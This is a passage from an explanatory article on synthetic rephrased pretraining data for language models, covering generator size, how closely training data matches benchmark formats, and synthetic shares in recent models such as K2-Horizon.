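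The benefit depends on the source corpus, consistent with the earlier finding that rephrasing helps FineWeb-Edu much more than DCLM. Mixing FineWeb-HQ with tutorials made from its own pages raised the score from 11.8 to 14.3. Doing the same with DCLM barely changed the score, from 13.8 to 13.7. Mixing natural text from FineWeb-HQ with tutorials made from DCLM raised the score to 14.8, higher than using either corpus for both the tutorials and the natural text.

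Rephrasing can also make poor pages useful. Replacing half of FineWeb-HQ with tutorials based on low-scoring pages raised the score to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result from a German project, which used Qwen3-8B to turn 84 billion tokens of mediocre German web text into 73 billion tokens of textbooks and blog posts. A model trained only on the rewrites performed about as well as models trained on better natural pages.

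*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* likewise reports that rephrasing helps less when the original text is better. This is compatible with DatologyAI's preference for good sources, because a good page can produce a better rewrite than a poor one even if there is less to improve.

Niklaus and colleagues used their results to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. SmolLM2-1.7B generated it in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took around 352,000 to generate REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens. The table version of FinePhrase, mixed with FineWeb-HQ, scored 17.2, compared with 13.8 for DCLM and 13.5 for Nemotron-CC's synthetic text.

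### When the data resembles the test

Much of that lead comes from a few benchmarks. With tables from SmolLM2, the score on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, was 18.7 points higher than with DCLM. That gain alone can add about 1.6 points to the average of twelve tests, nearly half of FinePhrase's lead of 3.4. Each table comes with a question and answer about it, a format very close to SQuAD's. Scores on HellaSwag, the text-continuation test, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data quality and "benchmark-format alignment" are different things.

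The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree about the best synthetic fraction. Niklaus and colleagues tried fractions from 10% to 90% and got the highest scores between 60% and 80%. In the experiments that measured loss on varied natural text, the best fraction was nearer 30%. A large share of questions in the training data helps a model score well on a benchmark made of questions, but it doesn't improve loss on novels or court opinions.

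Format can't explain all of the gain from rephrasing, though. *BeyondWeb* raised the share of natural conversational pages, such as FAQs and forum questions, from about 4% to 50%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, much less than it did with rephrasing. But natural forum pages only loosely resemble a multiple-choice test, so a generator's neat question-answer pairs might have a larger effect.

### How strong the generator must be

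Several teams have tested whether a larger generator produces better rewrites, with apparently different answers:

| Test | Sizes of generator (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 billion better than 3 billion; no further gain at 70 billion |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1, 3 and 8 billion | Accuracy of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Niklaus and colleagues, mathematical problems | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Scores of 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8 |
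| Niklaus and colleagues, guided rewrite | 0.27, 1 and 4 billion | Scores of 13.3, 13.7 and 14.6 |

Across the tests, very small generators are worse and very large ones are unnecessary. The results differ only in where the gains stop between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 0.4-point difference between the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter generators in *BeyondWeb* could be noise, since scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points when Niklaus and colleagues repeated some of their own runs with different random seeds.

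Whether a larger generator helps also depends on the task. For the guided-rewrite prompt, which asks the generator to analyse a page and plan its changes before rewriting it, a 4-billion-parameter model was clearly better than a 1-billion-parameter one. Turning a page into a mathematical problem evidently takes less skill, or at least the resulting data is useful even when the generator does it badly.

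A larger model might in principle benefit more from a better generator. Niklaus and colleagues checked this with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters:

| Model trained | Generator: 0.27 billion | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
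| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Generators above 1 billion parameters gave no consistent gain at any size. However, the largest model was trained on only about 3.4 tokens per parameter, so this result may not hold for long training runs.

The choice of model family can matter more than size. Across the four structured prompts, text from SmolLM2-1.7B gave an average score of 16.6, compared with 14.5 for Qwen 3 at the same size. SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical problems, only 68% of its texts had complete solutions, while every Qwen 3 text contained both a problem and a solution. But Qwen 3's output was very repetitive. In a sample of 10,000 of its texts, 76% began with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues think this uniformity made the data less useful. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically on rewriting tasks,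 which may also explain its higher score.

A generator's general ability poorly predicted the quality of its rewrites in *BeyondWeb* too. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores of four generators with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but its rewrites gave the best results, at 49.9%, compared with 48.9% to 49.5% for the other three.

A good instruction-following model with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters is enough for ordinary rephrasing. This makes sense because the source page supplies most of the content. None of these tests shows that a small generator is good enough to write textbooks or solve problems.

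### How much data is synthetic in current models

Recent projects use far more synthetic text than the controlled experiments did. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* reports that the company combined over 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion curated web tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models.

The most detailed recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (unrelated to Kimi K2). Four of the models, with 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The report puts the synthetic part at about 10 trillion, or 45%. It includes:

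- solutions to 250 million mathematical problems, with the generator's reasoning
- the same reasoning rewritten as study guides and dialogues
- programming tasks and their solutions
- plans, memoranda, lesson plans and other texts that draw on retrieved web pages

The true share of synthetic text is probably higher than 45%. The team based its final mixture on a trial mixture in which the categories for mathematical reasoning, code reasoning, instructions and texts based on retrieved pages add up to 45%. The web category also contains synthetic text, because it draws heavily on later versions of Nemotron-CC. About three quarters of the tokens the team kept from those versions are rewrites, translations or question-answer pairs.

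| Model or dataset | Tokens | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (2023) | 27 billion | 78% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | about 10 trillion, with repeats | at least 55% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 30% |
| Trinity | 20 trillion | about 50% |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 22 trillion | at least 45% |

These examples aren't fully independent evidence for synthetic data, because many developers use the same corpus. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also takes much of its English web text from Nemotron-CC. So does the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), whose developers repeat the synthetic and best natural parts for several epochs and leave out the large medium-quality part. They evidently expect a second pass over good rewrites to help the model more than a first pass over mediocre web pages.

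Some developers train only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it had the best scores for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than other models. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, an earlier release of SYNTH scored 10.0, below FineWeb-HQ's 11.8. The corpus teaches small models to answer questions and to say when they can't, so a test of general knowledge and text continuation puts it at a disadvantage.

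K2-Horizon is the best of these projects for studying scale because the developers varied model size while keeping the data fixed. After rescaling, the loss curves of the four models that shared the corpus were nearly identical. Training on a corpus that is about half synthetic can therefore be very regular up to 22 trillion tokens, well past the supposed plateau at 300 billion. But there is no matching series on natural text, so the curves can't show whether the synthetic data changed the exponent or the floor.

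The team also forecast how two candidate mixtures would perform in a much larger model. One had 37% web text and 4% instruction-style data by tokens, and the other had 23% and 13%. In trial runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture averaged higher on 13 benchmarks, 40.5 to 36.6. The team then fitted scaling laws to 33 small models for each mixture and used the predicted losses to estimate benchmark scores. At 31 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the web-heavy mixture was forecast to score higher, 57.4 to 55.1.

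The team chose the web-heavy mixture. The predicted reversal fits the pattern in which narrow, well-formatted data helps early and broad data helps later, but the forecast is for a model 20 times the size of the largest one in the fits, trained on about 340 times the most tokens used there. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate natural from synthetic data, because the web category contains many rewrites. The team never trained a large model on the instruction-heavy mixture, so the prediction remains untested.
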